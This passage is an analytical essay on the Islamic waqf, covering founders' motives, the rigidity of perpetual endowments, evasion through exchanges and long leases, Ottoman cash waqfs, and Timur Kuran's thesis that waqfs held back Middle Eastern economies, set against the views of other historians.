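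Founders also wanted people to remember them. They put their names on colleges and mosques, and some required worshippers to pray for them after every service. Such deeds could outlast the political order they were written under. Half a century after Turkey abolished its monarchy, congregations at some Anatolian mosques were still praying for the health of the reigning sultan in Istanbul.

Fear of confiscation was another motive, and in Kuran's view the main one for most founders outside the sultan's household. Sultans could not borrow enough in an emergency because their subjects did not trust them to repay, so they seized private fortunes, and waqf property was safer from seizure. Some officials endowed property they had taken from the state or from other people so that it would be harder to recover.

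Family waqfs seem to have been more common where confiscation was a greater risk. High officials in seventeenth-century Istanbul and nineteenth-century Egypt faced an unusual risk of confiscation and execution, which appears to have encouraged them to found family waqfs. In seventeenth-century Bursa, where confiscation was rare, only a small share of new waqfs were family waqfs.

Founders also used waqfs to avoid the fixed shares of Islamic inheritance law. A person could will away only a third of an estate, and among Sunnis could not use a will to favour one heir unless the others consented. The rest went to relatives in set proportions, with a daughter receiving half as much as a son. Suppose a widower whose only heirs are a son and two daughters owns an orchard that earns 400 coins a year. Under the inheritance rules, the son gets half the orchard, worth 200 a year, and each daughter gets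 a quarter, worth 100. If the father makes the orchard a waqf, he can keep it whole and give all the income to the son, divide it equally among the children, or leave some to a freed slave who could not have inherited.

Not all founders used this freedom against women. Between 1800 and 1860, 98% of family waqfs in Tripoli, in present-day Lebanon, included daughters among the beneficiaries, but 12% did in the Palestinian town of Nablus. Women founded 47% of new waqfs in Tripoli and 12% in Nablus. Eroğlu Memiş, who studied women founders in eighteenth-century Jerusalem, finds that a waqf let them protect their property, live on it and choose who would have it next.

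### A promise rulers would find hard to break

A ruler who promises to respect private property can break the promise the next time he needs money, so landowners have little reason to trust it unless something deters him. Economists call a promise backed by such a deterrent a credible commitment, and Kuran argues that the waqf was one. Because Muslims regarded endowed property as sacred, a ruler who seized it risked looking impious. Each ruler who left waqfs alone also made it harder for the next one to seize them. Rulers did sometimes seize waqfs, but much less readily than private estates.

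In exchange, founders paid for fountains, inns and schools, which kept the ruler's subjects contented and spared him the expense. The treasury lost revenue because waqfs usually received tax reductions or exemptions. Kuran argues that officials accepted the loss because they were wealthy themselves and wanted a safe place for their own property.

Nobody negotiated this bargain explicitly, so Kuran infers it from how the two sides behaved. As evidence, he notes that people expected the rich to share their good fortune, and that if a wealthy man founded no waqf, the sultan had a widely accepted excuse to confiscate his property. Kuran also cites a study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs by the historian Bahaeddin Yediyıldız. Only 7% of them served nobody outside the founder's family, while 75% were family waqfs that also spent significant sums on outsiders, and 18% were purely charitable.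 On these figures, most families who wanted protection had to give something to outsiders in return.

Founders look much less generous in the Istanbul deeds. Adıgüzel and Kuran find that about two-thirds of the deeds supported the founder or the founder's relatives as a primary purpose, while at most 6.1% helped the poor. About 11% paid for other non-religious services. Most of those supplied water, and founders often put the fountain near their own houses and ran a pipe indoors.

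The difference comes partly from which waqfs the historians counted. Yediyıldız's sample of 324 included the great foundations of sultans and their circle. Adıgüzel and Kuran left out nearly all of these foundations because they made up less than 3% of Istanbul's waqfs. Adıgüzel and Kuran also separated what a waqf funded immediately from what it would fund later. İskender's neighbours would hear no recitations until his last descendant died, so counting the recitations as a current service would make his waqf look more public-spirited than it was.

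The bargain therefore fits officials and courtiers better than it fits İskender. By Kuran's account, members of the ruling class founded 80% to 90% of Turkish waqfs in the eighteenth century, whereas about a quarter of the founders in the Istanbul sample were commoners. Adıgüzel and Kuran had expected people outside the ruling circle to spend less on the public, because they had less to gain from keeping it content. It is less clear why rulers tolerated thousands of waqfs that gave them so little. Kuran's best answer is that the officials who might have objected were founding family waqfs too.

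### Static perpetuity and the obedient manager

Founders could choose among hundreds of purposes. Kuran counts this as a strength, because many people trying different things could learn from one another's failures. Once a waqf was founded, however, static perpetuity fixed both its purpose and its management, and managers had to follow the founder's conditions exactly, according to *Role of Waqf in the Welfare of the Ummah* (2021).

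Kuran illustrates the problem of a fixed purpose with an imaginary caravanserai, an inn for travelling merchants and their animals. A founder builds one on a busy trade route and endows it richly. Two centuries later the trade moves elsewhere and the inn stands idle. Unless the deed gave the mutawalli discretion, he cannot spend the income on a port that merchants now use, or even on another caravanserai.

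Even a waqf with a useful purpose could waste its property. In another of Kuran's examples, the founder requires a farm to grow cabbages, so the mutawalli cannot plant apple trees, even if apples would earn more for the same beneficiaries. The mutawalli could have switched if the founder had asked only for farm income. If the deed did not provide for repairs, the mutawalli could not in principle cut the staff's wages for a year to mend the roof. Nor could he share the cost of water pipes with a neighbouring waqf unless the deed let him pool his waqf's money.

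The examples show what the law required of managers (mutawallis), but not how often they obeyed. Some deeds also gave managers wide powers, including istibdal, the exchange of one asset for another.

Founders had good reason to want strict terms, because they would not be there to catch a mutawalli who stole or gave jobs to his friends. A judge could also check a detailed list of duties more easily than a general instruction to do good. When the waqf took shape, the economy changed little over most people's lifetimes, so a founder who specified cabbages had little reason to expect that anyone would regret it.

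### The fallback to the poor and the single round of changes

Jurists did plan for purposes that could no longer be served. Kuran describes poor relief as the final purpose of every waqf, so the idle caravanserai's income would eventually go to a public shelter or a soup kitchen. Under the same rule, the poor would have received the rent from the widow's mill at the deserted ford. But several schools of law put the founder's relatives first when the named beneficiaries died out. In Istanbul the money was often supposed to go to the poor of distant Medina. Adıgüzel and Kuran find that little of it arrived, because managers had often run down or stolen the assets and local elites took much of what remained.

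The fallback also did not apply when a purpose declined gradually. If an inn still lodged a dozen merchants a year, it still served its purpose, and its mutawalli had to keep heating the rooms.

In 2001, Kuran also saw the opposite risk, that as more purposes lapsed, more money would go to poor relief whether or not the poor needed it. By the end of the eighteenth century, charitable kitchens in Istanbul were feeding up to 30,000 people a day, and some scholars blamed them for encouraging idleness. That worry is less convincing because few of the Istanbul deeds provided for the poor directly, and judges counted even rich clerics as "poor".

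Ottoman deeds usually contained a standard list of changes that the mutawalli could make to how the waqf was run. Unless the deed provided otherwise, he and his successors could use the list only once between them. Suppose the list let the mutawalli of the cabbage farm change the crop, and he planted apples in 1650. If disease killed the trees in 1750, his successor would have no power to plant anything else.

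A founder could leave managers more discretion by writing a less detailed deed. Because the poor were always the final beneficiary, a brief statement of purpose was enough to make a waqf valid. Maliki jurists even accepted a waqf whose founder dedicated a house without naming any purpose, and applied the income to charity. Managers also had some discretion when the purpose was narrow. If a founder had endowed help for the victims of a particular flood, the mutawalli could later help victims of another flood or other natural disaster, but he could not build a dam to prevent floods, since that was a new purpose.

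### The soup kitchen in Jerusalem

The Haseki Sultan complex in Jerusalem shows how these rules affected a large and well-funded waqf. Its founder, Hurrem, known in Europe as Roxelana, came to the Ottoman court as a slave and married Sultan Suleyman the Magnificent. Jerusalem Story, a website on the city's history, dates the foundation to 24 May 1552. According to the website's *Takiyya Khaski Sultan or the public kitchen of founder Khaski Sultan, Jerusalem*, the complex included a mosque, 55 rooms, a bathhouse, a caravanserai, stables and the city's second soup kitchen.

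To pay for it, Hurrem endowed 26 entire villages in Palestine and Lebanon, along with shops, a covered bazaar, two soap works, eleven flour mills and two bathhouses. For centuries, the income supported the kitchen, the mosque and two hostels for pilgrims and travellers.

Kuran remarks that Hurrem could legally have spent the money on lepers in Bosnia. But the Ottomans wanted Arab support in Palestine, which they had conquered only a few decades earlier, and her husband, the sultan, could have withdrawn her privileges if she had ignored his priorities. For foundations from the sultan's circle, a high official, often not a cleric, approved the deed instead of an ordinary judge.

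At many Ottoman public kitchens, scholars, officials and the waqf's own staff ate before the destitute, who got whatever was left. Adıgüzel and Kuran cite research by the historian Oded Peri showing that administrators of the Jerusalem kitchen interpreted the deed's phrase "the poor and the humble, the weak and the needy" broadly enough to include high local officials.

They were stricter about staff. By 1789, 237 years after its foundation, the waqf was handling more money than before, and some employees wanted it to hire a money changer. The mutawalli refused. Hurrem had not provided for the post, and Kuran explains the refusal by the rule that a manager could not add a post the founder had not authorised. The mutawalli may also have wanted to save the salary. But if he had made the appointment, he would have had to justify it from the deed, and a judge could have overruled him.

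## How managers and judges got round the founder's terms

The administrators of Hurrem's kitchen in Jerusalem refused to hire a money changer she had not provided for, yet an Ottoman governor got himself onto the payroll and used the waqf for patronage. According to Kuran, the government in Istanbul tried repeatedly to trim the list of beneficiaries, but after every crackdown the managers resumed adding members of the upper classes. Managers clearly could depart from a founder's terms, but historians disagree about whether they could do so easily enough to keep waqfs useful as conditions changed.

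Managers used exchanges and long leases to change the property that earned a waqf's income. Changing what the income paid for was harder, and usually required an unclear deed, a sympathetic judge or a ruler.

### Exchanging the property

Through istibdal, a manager could swap a ruined shop for a sound one, or sell it and buy another. The new shop became waqf property on the old terms. He needed a clause in the deed or a court's approval, and Schoenblum adds that he might have to reinvest the proceeds in property of the same kind. Some schools of law did not allow exchanges at all. Where they were lawful but the deed was silent, judges presumed that the founder had forbidden them unless the property produced no income at all. Schoenblum cites a study of endowments in Jerusalem under British rule which found that few founders provided for a sale and some expressly forbade exchanges.

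They had reason to worry, because exchanges made stealing easy. A manager could trade the waqf's valuable farm for his uncle's poor one and bribe the judge to rule the trade necessary. In the early sixteenth century, shortly before the Ottomans conquered Egypt, a judge there ruled that the land under the al-Azhar complex could go to a buyer who wanted a site for a mansion.

After the conquest, the new rulers executed Tarabulsi, a Hanafi judge who had permitted an istibdal. *Egyptian Waqfs Under the Ottomans* suggests that he had probably weighed the case carefully, and that the regime may have executed him to show that it would not tolerate embezzlement. The punishment was extreme, but it shows why a cautious judge might prefer to refuse an istibdal.

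### Leases that turned into ownership

Classical law limited leases of waqf property to one year, or three years for land. The limit made it harder for a tenant to take over the property, but a tenant who might have to leave within a year had little reason to repair it. Managers therefore signed long contracts that lapsed for a few days at intervals and then resumed, or signed a whole series of short contracts in one sitting. In many Arab cities tenants held waqf land on a perpetual lease called a hikr, which let them build on the land and keep it as long as they paid the ground rent.

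The Ottoman version was the ijaratayn, or "double rent". If, for example, fire destroyed a shop and the waqf that owned it had no money to rebuild, a tenant paid a large sum at the start, roughly the value of the property, to fund the rebuilding. He then paid a small annual rent. Cizakca (2010), in *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited*, reports that the annual rent ranged from a thirtieth to less than a hundredth of the first payment. For a shop worth 3,000 coins, the tenant would pay 3,000 at once and then between 27 and 100 a year. In return he might hold the shop for as long as 90 years.

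A judge had to approve the double-rent contract and find that the waqf was in dire need. A law of 1611–12 gave the practice a firmer legal basis after a series of fires in Istanbul. Jurists justified it by the maxim that "necessity makes lawful that which is prohibited" (Güçlü 2009, *Transformation of Waqf Property in the Nineteenth Century Ottoman Empire*). Managers later used double rents for properties that had not burned, and the state had little reason to interfere while the waqfs benefited.

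The waqf got its new building but gradually lost the property, because a tenant who had handed over the full value of a shop tended to treat it as his own. He could transfer the lease, and legal changes in 1833 and 1867 let tenants leave their leases to their children and other relatives. Kuran describes heirs who claimed outright ownership after generations of occupation, sometimes using bribery or force. This was easiest when the waqf's documents had disappeared. It is hard to measure how much property waqfs lost this way, partly because the new owners often turned it into waqfs of their own.

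Older histories treat double rents as a symptom of Ottoman decline, but Güçlü sees a practical government adapting the law to people's needs. Both readings can be true of the same shop, since the city got a working building while the waqf's beneficiaries were left with a small fixed rent.

### Unclear deeds, judges' orders and rulers' discretion

When a deed was lost, damaged or suspiciously altered, a court could use its supervisory powers to change how the waqf was run, or even its purpose. A clear deed could also be disputed, because some judges followed the founder's plain words and others followed the apparent intention. Litigants fought over the meaning of a single conjunction.

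Judges could also order changes that the deed did not mention, for the good of the beneficiaries or the wider community. Sixteenth-century Ottoman builders took over waqf land in this way, sometimes without paying full compensation. People who lost out could protest that the judge had violated the founder's terms, but the judge tended to prevail if the public supported him and his opponents were badly organised.

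Rulers had the most freedom with the largest foundations. Hoexter, in *The Idea of Charity*, traces this to *siyasa*, the discretion that Hanafi jurists allowed rulers to protect the public interest. Her main example is the endowment in Algiers for the poor of Mecca and Medina. Many family waqfs named those cities' poor as their final beneficiaries, so when a family died out, its waqf passed to the endowment. According to a summary of her book *Endowments, rulers, and community*, the endowment grew from almost nothing to nearly 1,750 properties in the two centuries before the French conquest.

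The government of Algiers appointed four men, two from the Turkish military elite and two from the local population, to run endowments whose founders had meant the money for the poor of Mecca and Medina. The government decided how much to send there and spent some of the rest on other public needs.

### The historians who stress flexibility

The managers in Algiers also dealt actively in property. Islamic law allowed exchanges and perpetual leases as exceptional remedies for dilapidated buildings. Hoexter's article *Adaptation to changing circumstances* (1997) shows that in the last decades of Ottoman rule the managers used them for buildings in good condition too, provided the waqf gained. She concludes that such devices kept waqfs from becoming a serious obstacle to development, but she links the policy to conditions particular to Algiers and its large public foundations. Managers appointed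 by the government also had less to fear from a hostile lawsuit than a family living off one orchard.

Ronald Jennings found a similar pragmatism in sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea. Managers there carried out repairs and adjusted payments to market conditions. They let unproductive property at low rents, on leases long enough that tenants would want to improve it. The managers of one bathhouse needed official permission for repairs, and judges granted it in the cases Jennings examined. Some of Trabzon's founders had explicitly told their managers to use their own judgement in business. Because those managers were following the deed, their record is evidence of what a well-drafted waqf could do, but we can learn little from it about waqfs whose founders allowed less discretion.

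Haim Gerber's best example concerns a waqf's purpose. In the seventeenth century the congregation of a richly endowed mosque moved away, and somebody asked a Palestinian mufti, a jurist who gave legal opinions, whether the endowment could support another mosque. He answered that "there is room for disagreement and permission for individual interpretation". He allowed the transfer because he thought it reasonable, without appealing to the founder's intentions or to a clause in the deed.

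The same reasoning could have rescued the widow's mill at the deserted ford. But nobody had to follow a mufti's opinion, and Güçlü warns that collections of such opinions cannot show how often a problem arose. The mufti was also considering a move from one mosque to another, a much smaller change than giving a mosque's income to a school.

### Kuran's reply

Kuran accepts these examples but thinks they prove less than they seem to. His main objection is that court records don't show changes that nobody attempted. If the mutawalli of the cabbage farm considers planting apples but expects a lawsuit and keeps planting cabbages, the court has nothing to record. The archives therefore over-represent managers who thought a change was worth the trouble, and a historian who relies on them will find more flexibility than most waqfs had.

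Managers had reason to expect lawsuits. A new waqf usually deprived some of the founder's relatives of an inheritance, which they could recover if a court dissolved the waqf. Kuran cites a Palestinian widow who sued her only son. He claimed that his father had put everything into a waqf that limited what the women of the family received, but she won inheritance shares for herself and her daughters. People with no stake in a waqf might also report wrongdoing, hoping to extract concessions from the family. Since judges read deeds differently, a manager could not be sure that even a sensible change would survive a challenge.

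Kuran also argues that routine evasion weakened respect for the law. If a manager has to break a rule to mend a roof, honest people get used to breaking rules and become harder to tell from thieves. He connects this with modern corruption. In an index published in 2000, on which ten means least corrupt, western European countries averaged 7.7 and five mainly Muslim countries in the Middle East and North Africa averaged 4.3.

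This is the weakest part of Kuran's reply. Those countries differ in many other ways, and he concedes that comparable figures do not exist for even 25 years earlier. He also notes that managers of charitable trusts in England and America have poor incentives, because the beneficiaries are too scattered to press for better management and no competitor can take their customers. Some of the corruption in waqfs would probably have occurred even under looser rules.

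Kuran's point about missing records is stronger, but a lack of evidence cannot show how many useful changes managers gave up. Historians could look for the results instead. If the founder's terms were costly, waqf buildings should have stood in ruins for longer after a fire than private buildings on the same street, and the gap should have narrowed once double rents became common. Waqf farms should have been slower than their neighbours to take up profitable crops, and waqfs whose deeds allowed exchanges should have kept more of their income than those whose deeds forbade them. Large differences would support Kuran's view, and small ones Hoexter's. To measure them, historians could match the Istanbul deeds collected by Adıgüzel and Kuran, which record what founders permitted, with later court audits and income registers.

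### Money as an endowment

The capital of a cash waqf was money lent out at a return. The manager could move it from a farmer to a weaver as soon as a loan fell due, without an exchange or a long lease. But cash waqfs seemed to break both the requirement that endowed property be land or buildings and the Islamic ban on interest.

Hanafi law offered some support for endowments of money. The early jurist al-Shaybani accepted endowments of movable property where local custom did, and another, Zufar, accepted money as well. Zufar wanted the manager to invest it in a business partnership and spend the profits on the waqf's purpose. Ottoman managers usually lent it instead. A borrower would commonly pledge his house, go on living there and pay "rent" on it until he repaid the loan.

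Some modern jurists argue that these payments were a share of the borrower's profits. Cizakca tested this idea on 1,563 cash waqfs in Bursa between 1667 and 1805. Profits would have risen and fallen with business, but all except four of the waqfs earned a steady 9% to 12%. In economic terms that is interest, although Ottoman courts did not classify it as such. The legal distinction still matters to some scholars, including Islahi, who objects in *Cash waqf* that the title of Jon Mandaville's standard study, *Usurious Piety*, is misleading.

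Ottoman judges had approved cash waqfs for more than a century before Çivizade, the chief military judge of the empire's European provinces, attacked them. Karataş (2010) recounts in *The Cash Waqfs Debate of 1545-1548* that Çivizade argued that the legal authority for them was weak and that careless managers would open the way to usury. Sultan Suleyman banned the practice in 1545. Ebussuud, the empire's chief mufti, defended it. Another defender, Bali Baba, wrote that he had copies of cash waqf deeds that Çivizade himself had endorsed. Çivizade replied that he had not understood the danger at the time. Çivizade died in 1547, and the sultan lifted the ban the next year.

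Kuran says that defenders of the cash waqf appealed to its popularity and made no legal case for it. But popularity was itself a legal argument if custom could make an endowment of movable property valid. By the sixteenth century, cash waqfs made up more than half of new Ottoman waqfs, though most were small. Jurists had openly relaxed the basic rule that endowed property must be immovable because people wanted them to, which is better evidence of flexibility than quiet evasions are.

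Founders then brought the rigidity back. In 1676 Mehmed Ali of Bursa gave a manager 50 grus (silver coins) to lend at about 10%, with the proceeds paying for a yearly banquet for the poor. He then demanded the money back, and the judge refused. Abu Hanifa had held that a founder could revoke a waqf until a court ruled otherwise, so founders like Mehmed Ali routinely sued for their endowments, intending to lose, to make them irrevocable. English donors had also lost lawsuits on purpose, in their case to transfer land to a monastery.

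The interest rate was usually fixed along with the purpose. One eighteenth-century founder required loans at exactly 10%, and only to merchants based in the town of Amasya. Moneylenders could charge whatever the market would bear. Cizakca compares the average return on Bursa's cash waqfs with rates that French merchants and other sources reported in Istanbul:

| Period | Bursa cash waqfs | Istanbul market |
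|---|---|---|
| 1555 | 10.8% | 20% |
| 1667–1672 | 10.8% | 25% |
| 1692–1698 | 10.6–10.8% | 20% |
| 1748–1749 | 11.5% | 10% |

### Managers who borrowed from their own waqfs

A gap of nine percentage points or more would have tempted managers. A manager could not raise the waqf's rate, but he could borrow its money himself and lend it to a moneylender in Istanbul. Kuran reports that managers in Bursa did this. Cizakca infers it from the Bursa registers, which show that between 1749 and 1823 managers increasingly borrowed from the waqfs they ran, but not what they did with the money.

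The sums given for individual managers are small. In 1767 Halil Efendi earned about 76 grus for managing seven waqfs and borrowed 14 from two of them. His successor, Ahmet Efendi, borrowed 79 grus in 1785, more than his salary of 50.5. Even if he had lent it all at an interest rate ten percentage points above the one he paid, he would have made about 8 grus a year.

The dates are also a problem, because the large profits and the recorded borrowing belong to different periods. The registers record borrowers' names only from 1749, by which time the gap in the table had disappeared. It is possible, as Cizakca suggests, that managers helped to close the gap by bringing more money to the market.

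Jennings found a clearer case in Cyprus, where a founder had set the lending rate at 10% but the manager lent to the poor at 20% or 30%. The court noticed, and the manager was accused of fraud.

Cizakca also traced how long Bursa's cash waqfs lasted. Of the 761 he could identify individually between 1555 and 1823, 148 (about 19%) survived for more than a century. Kuran takes this as a sign of how much damage fixed rates did. But the figure is a minimum, because clerks often left out the district name Cizakca needed to follow a waqf from one register to the next. Waqfs founded after 1723 also could not reach a century before the registers end. Most importantly, nobody had measured how many waqfs of land and buildings lasted that long, so it is unclear whether 19% was low.

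The surviving waqfs tended to grow. In 1785, the district waqf of Orhan Gazi had 2,729 grus out on loan to twenty people. It earned 257.5 grus, spent 86.5 on its purposes and staff, and added the other 171 to its capital. Cizakca examined 36 of the long-lived waqfs and found that 29 had increased their original capital, either by saving in this way or through gifts from other waqfs. He concludes that growth helped them survive. It may have, but a waqf that lasted a hundred years also had more time to receive gifts, and he does not compare these waqfs with the ones that failed.

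### Control without authority

Few waqfs were completely beyond living control. Tenants in Istanbul turned leases into something close to ownership, and the government of Algiers spent money meant for Mecca. The founder's terms removed the authority to make such changes openly, which affected who gained from them. When market rates rose, a manager in Bursa could not lawfully earn more for the waqf, but he could borrow from it cheaply and keep any profit for himself.

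A manager, a long-term tenant or a governor could use his position to alter a waqf. The poor could ask a judge to enforce the deed, but they had no recognised way to demand better terms if the existing ones had become useless. Even useful changes were insecure. A manager who had quietly replaced cabbages with apple trees could not defend the change by citing its success, and the next judge might order him to dig them up.

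## Whether waqfs held back Middle Eastern economies

Timur Kuran argues that waqfs helped turn the Middle East from one of the world's richer regions into one of its poorer ones. In his account, they held a large share of the region's property, and static perpetuity kept it in uses that suited the economy less and less. Small losses, such as the income one waqf lost because its manager feared a lawsuit if he stopped growing cabbages, added up over centuries. The losses grew once the economy began to change quickly. Europeans had trusts and corporations, which were easier to adapt, but Islamic law had no corporation.

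Kuran (2003), in *Why the Middle East Is Economically Underdeveloped*, lists the waqf as one of three obstacles, along with the absence of the corporation and an inheritance law that hindered people from building up capital. Even if Kuran were right on every point, the waqf would explain only part of the region's decline. Historians have counted some of the property that waqfs held, but they have had to infer most of the economic harm waqfs did.

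### How much property waqfs held

Kuran collected estimates of waqf property in 2001 and added more in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (2013).

| Place | Date | Property in waqfs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1800 or 1923 | Three-quarters of the land | Official opinions and reports |
| Egypt | 1517 | Half of the land | Ottoman land survey |
| Egypt | About 1923 | One-eighth of cultivated land | Earlier scholarship |
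| Iran | About 1923 | One-seventh of cultivated land | Earlier scholarship |
| Algeria | Mid-19th century | Half of agricultural land | Earlier scholarship |
| Tunisia | 1883 | One-third of agricultural land | Earlier scholarship |
| City of Algiers | 1830 | Half of the buildings | French land survey |
| Damascus and surroundings | 1922 | More than half of real estate | Historians' impressions |

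The figure for Turkey is the least reliable. In 2001 Kuran put it at three-quarters of arable land at the founding of the republic in 1923. In 2013 he gave the same fraction for all landed property in 1800, citing a book from 1853. Schoenblum applies it to land and buildings when the Ottoman Empire broke up. Komilov (2023), in *The Evolution of the Institution of Waqf in its Historical Context*, applies it to the Arabian Peninsula and other territories. Because the fraction stays the same while the date, place and kind of property change, it may well have begun as a guess.

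Kuran infers that waqfs controlled roughly a third of the productive land in the whole Ottoman Empire at the end of the eighteenth century. About 20,000 waqfs then had a combined income equal to a third of the state's total revenue, and he assumes that people farming waqf land paid at the same rate as people farming land whose taxes went to the state.

Waqf income is an uncertain guide to how much land waqfs held. If the state had drawn all its revenue from land at that rate, waqfs would have held one acre for every three that yielded state revenue, or a quarter of the total. If the state drew only half its revenue from land, the waqf share rises to 40%. Waqfs also collected rent from shops and houses, so their share of the farmland would be lower than these estimates.

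Statistical samples from Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey, provide better evidence. Waqfs there received 27% of tax revenue in 1530, 26.8% in the seventeenth century and 15.8% in the nineteenth, when the state was taking many of them over. About half of the Ottoman treasury's tax revenue came from real estate, so Kuran concludes that waqfs had at least half of all revenue from land and buildings until the nineteenth century. This follows if real estate supplied half of all taxes, including those that went to waqfs, because the waqfs' 27% of taxes would be 54% of that half. If real estate supplied half of only the treasury's own share, the waqfs' portion would be about 43%.

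The Anatolian samples also cast doubt on Kuran's earlier view that waqfs steadily accumulated property. He reasoned in 2001 that because endowed property tended to stay endowed, waqfs must have held less in earlier times. Yet their share of Anatolian tax revenue barely changed between 1530 and the seventeenth century. Perhaps tenants and officials were taking property out of waqfs about as fast as founders put it in.

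Waqfs clearly held enough property for their efficiency to matter. But the totals combine very different endowments. Family waqfs were typically tiny, and much of the wealth belonged to the foundations of sultans and their circle. Rulers could change the terms of these foundations most freely, so only part of all waqf property was under the strictest rules.

### Whether the property earned less than it could

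Kuran gives the example of a school endowed in 1400 with five teachers, including one for geography. The deed names the geography textbook. After Europeans reach the Americas, the textbook is wrong, but the deed still requires the school to use it.

His general argument relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that property is sure to reach its best use only if owners can trade their rights at little cost. A waqf deed restricted sales and leases, and getting a judge's approval took time and money. These obstacles must have prevented some worthwhile exchanges. This reasoning shows that there was a loss, but not how large it was.

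Supervision was also weak. In the Anatolian town of Sivas, 74% of the 1,902 waqf managers whose tenure ended between 1700 and 1850 died in office. Courts dismissed very few for incompetence. One man lost his position when he could no longer read the Qur'an, which was among his duties.

In Kuran's sample of 1,544 lawsuits about waqfs in seventeenth-century Istanbul, fewer than 2% involved an accusation that a manager had mismanaged the waqf. He gives the number as six in one passage and 26 in a note. He thinks accusations were rare because beneficiaries had no right to see the accounts and had to prove that the manager had broken the deed, not just managed the waqf badly. The low number could also mean that most beneficiaries were fairly content.

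Kuran does not compare what waqf farms earned with what private farms earned. The comparison might not favour private owners. Officials could seize a private orchard, and heirs divided it every generation, whereas a waqf orchard stayed in one piece even if its planting rules were foolish. Static perpetuity could have made a waqf perform worse than a well-run modern company but no worse than neighbouring property.

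### When the economy began to change faster

Kuran thinks the waqf suited the slow economy in which jurists designed it, and that its defects became serious only later. The same rule could do more damage in a faster-changing economy. Suppose a waqf needs fifty years to get round a bad term in its deed. If income from the best alternative use grows 0.1% a year faster than income from the use the founder prescribed, the waqf ends the fifty years earning about 95% of what it could, compared with about 37% if the difference is 2% a year.

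Kuran's evidence for the nineteenth century comes mainly from city services. Residents who knew Europe complained about the roads, sewers, lighting, fire protection and water supply in Middle Eastern cities. Waqfs had typically piped water to a public fountain, but households now wanted it indoors, which required a network that no single founder had planned. New kinds of transport created a need for traffic management, which waqfs had never supplied. He thinks the cities had enough wealth, but too much of it was committed to purposes that people had chosen long before.

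The complaints are evidence, but they came from an unusual group of expatriates and well-travelled locals, who were comparing their streets with the well-off neighbourhoods of London and Paris. Kuran himself says that reformers exaggerated the waqf's inefficiency, and that Western governments disliked waqfs partly because waqfs kept desirable property out of Western citizens' hands.

The dates are also awkward for this explanation. Kuran puts the great acceleration in technology at about 1750, yet finds clear signs of economic backwardness in the Middle East by the eighteenth century. Faster change can explain why the gap with Europe widened, but is less able to explain why there was already a gap.

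### Merton College and the European alternatives

Europe had rigid endowments too. In 1264 Walter de Merton set up a house to support scholars at Oxford. Gaudiosi writes in *The Influence of the Islamic Law of Waqf* that it began as an unincorporated charitable trust very similar to a waqf. In a line Kuran quotes, she remarks that its statutes, if written in Arabic, "could surely be accepted as a waqf instrument".

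Gaudiosi believes that Islamic law influenced the English trust. Kuran finds it plausible that Crusaders brought the idea home, although Merton never named the waqf as his model. Other legal historians trace the trust to Roman or Germanic law. Wherever the idea came from, English and Muslim founders could begin with much the same kind of document.

Merton College became a corporation in 1274, ten years after its first statutes, and its new system of government became the model for other colleges at Oxford and Cambridge. A madrasa, the Islamic college of law, could not incorporate because Islamic law had no corporate form. If a madrasa's deed fixed the subjects and salaries, its manager could ask a judge for help, but its teachers could not vote to change them, as the professors at an incorporated university could.

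Incorporation did not remove every restriction. Kuran notes that a corporation's charter defined its mission, so a college could not spend its money on poor relief. Merton's history shows that English law let a college move from fixed terms to self-government, but one example is not enough to estimate how much richer this freedom made England.

Endowments that stayed trusts also became easier to adapt. English businessmen used trusts in place of corporations in the eighteenth century, when incorporation required an act of Parliament. Later trusts managed investment portfolios or held a majority of a company's voting shares. Schoenblum finds that legislators repeatedly removed obstacles to using trusts, but tended to add regulation to waqfs or ban them outright.

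Changing an older trust could still be hard, but an authority existed that could approve the change. In 1526 the officials of a Dutch hospital travelled to Rome, which had that authority, for permission to take over a bankrupt monastery's assets. European families also had the entail, which kept an estate together for the founder's descendants. The law limited the founder's control to between two and four generations, depending on the region, and the living beneficiaries could cancel the entail by agreement.

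Kuran concedes that Europe differed from the Middle East only in degree, but argues that small differences can compound, as each new organisation makes the next easier to found, and produce a huge gap after several centuries. That may be true, but it makes the argument difficult to test. If a small legal difference can produce a large economic gap, the size of the gap does not show how much more flexible European endowments were.

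### The company that was not a corporation

In 1851 investors in Istanbul founded a ferry company, Şirket-i Hayriye, with 2,000 tradable shares. Kuran (2005), in *The Absence of the Corporation in Islamic Law*, identifies it as the Ottoman Empire's first predominantly Muslim-owned joint-stock company. Sultan Abdülmecid, the largest shareholder, had noticed that foreigners and minorities owned all the large, permanent businesses, and he wanted Muslims to start some.

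A traditional Islamic partnership ended if any partner died or withdrew, so most partnerships had only two or three members and did not last long. Tradable shares solved this problem for the ferry company, which could keep operating when a shareholder sold out or died.

But the company was not a legal person. If it had been a corporation, a bankrupt shareholder's creditors could have taken his shares but not a ferry. Instead, they could in principle force the whole company to liquidate. Kuran thinks the sultan's involvement would have made them hesitate, a protection that ordinary companies lacked.

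Over the next half-century, foreigners and minorities under foreign protection, who could use foreign courts, founded most of the new companies, including 43 of the 46 on one list. The Ottoman parliament passed a law of corporations after 1908. A list of 58 companies founded between 1908 and 1920 includes 56 corporations, and Muslims alone founded 28 of those. The number of non-profit associations founded in Istanbul also rose, from 36 in the decade before 1908 to 438 in the decade that followed.

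These are some of the best numbers in Kuran's work because they show what people did when the law changed, but they do not isolate the law's effect. A revolution in 1908 restored the constitution and ended three decades of autocratic rule, so people who had wanted to form associations for years gained political freedom as well as a legal form.

The numbers also concern corporations, not waqfs. To connect the two, Kuran has to explain why Islamic law went without corporations for so long, when Muslim jurists could have borrowed a rudimentary version from Roman law. He suggests that early jurists wanted to unite the Muslim community and had no use for a device that might help factions organise. In western Europe, however, rulers were too weak to stop monasteries, guilds and towns from declaring themselves corporations. The Catholic Church began to call itself a corporation during its struggle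 with emperors and kings in the eleventh and twelfth centuries.

Anyone who wanted to fund a lasting school or hospital could already do so through a waqf, so wealth that might have supported a campaign for corporations went into waqfs instead. Judges, managers and beneficiaries also gained an interest in keeping waqf law as it was. Merchants would have profited from corporations but were too weak to change the law, and rulers saw no businesses large enough to be worth encouraging for their tax revenue.

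This is a reasonable account of why something did not happen, but we have no failed campaign to examine. Partnership and inheritance law kept the merchants' partnerships small, and would have done so even if nobody had ever founded a waqf.

### Towns without town governments

In his political argument, Kuran starts by asking why waqfs seldom acted together to restrain a ruler, even though they had money, respected managers and thousands of people who depended on them. European universities, guilds and towns did act together to restrain rulers, and towns sometimes joined forces against a royal tax.

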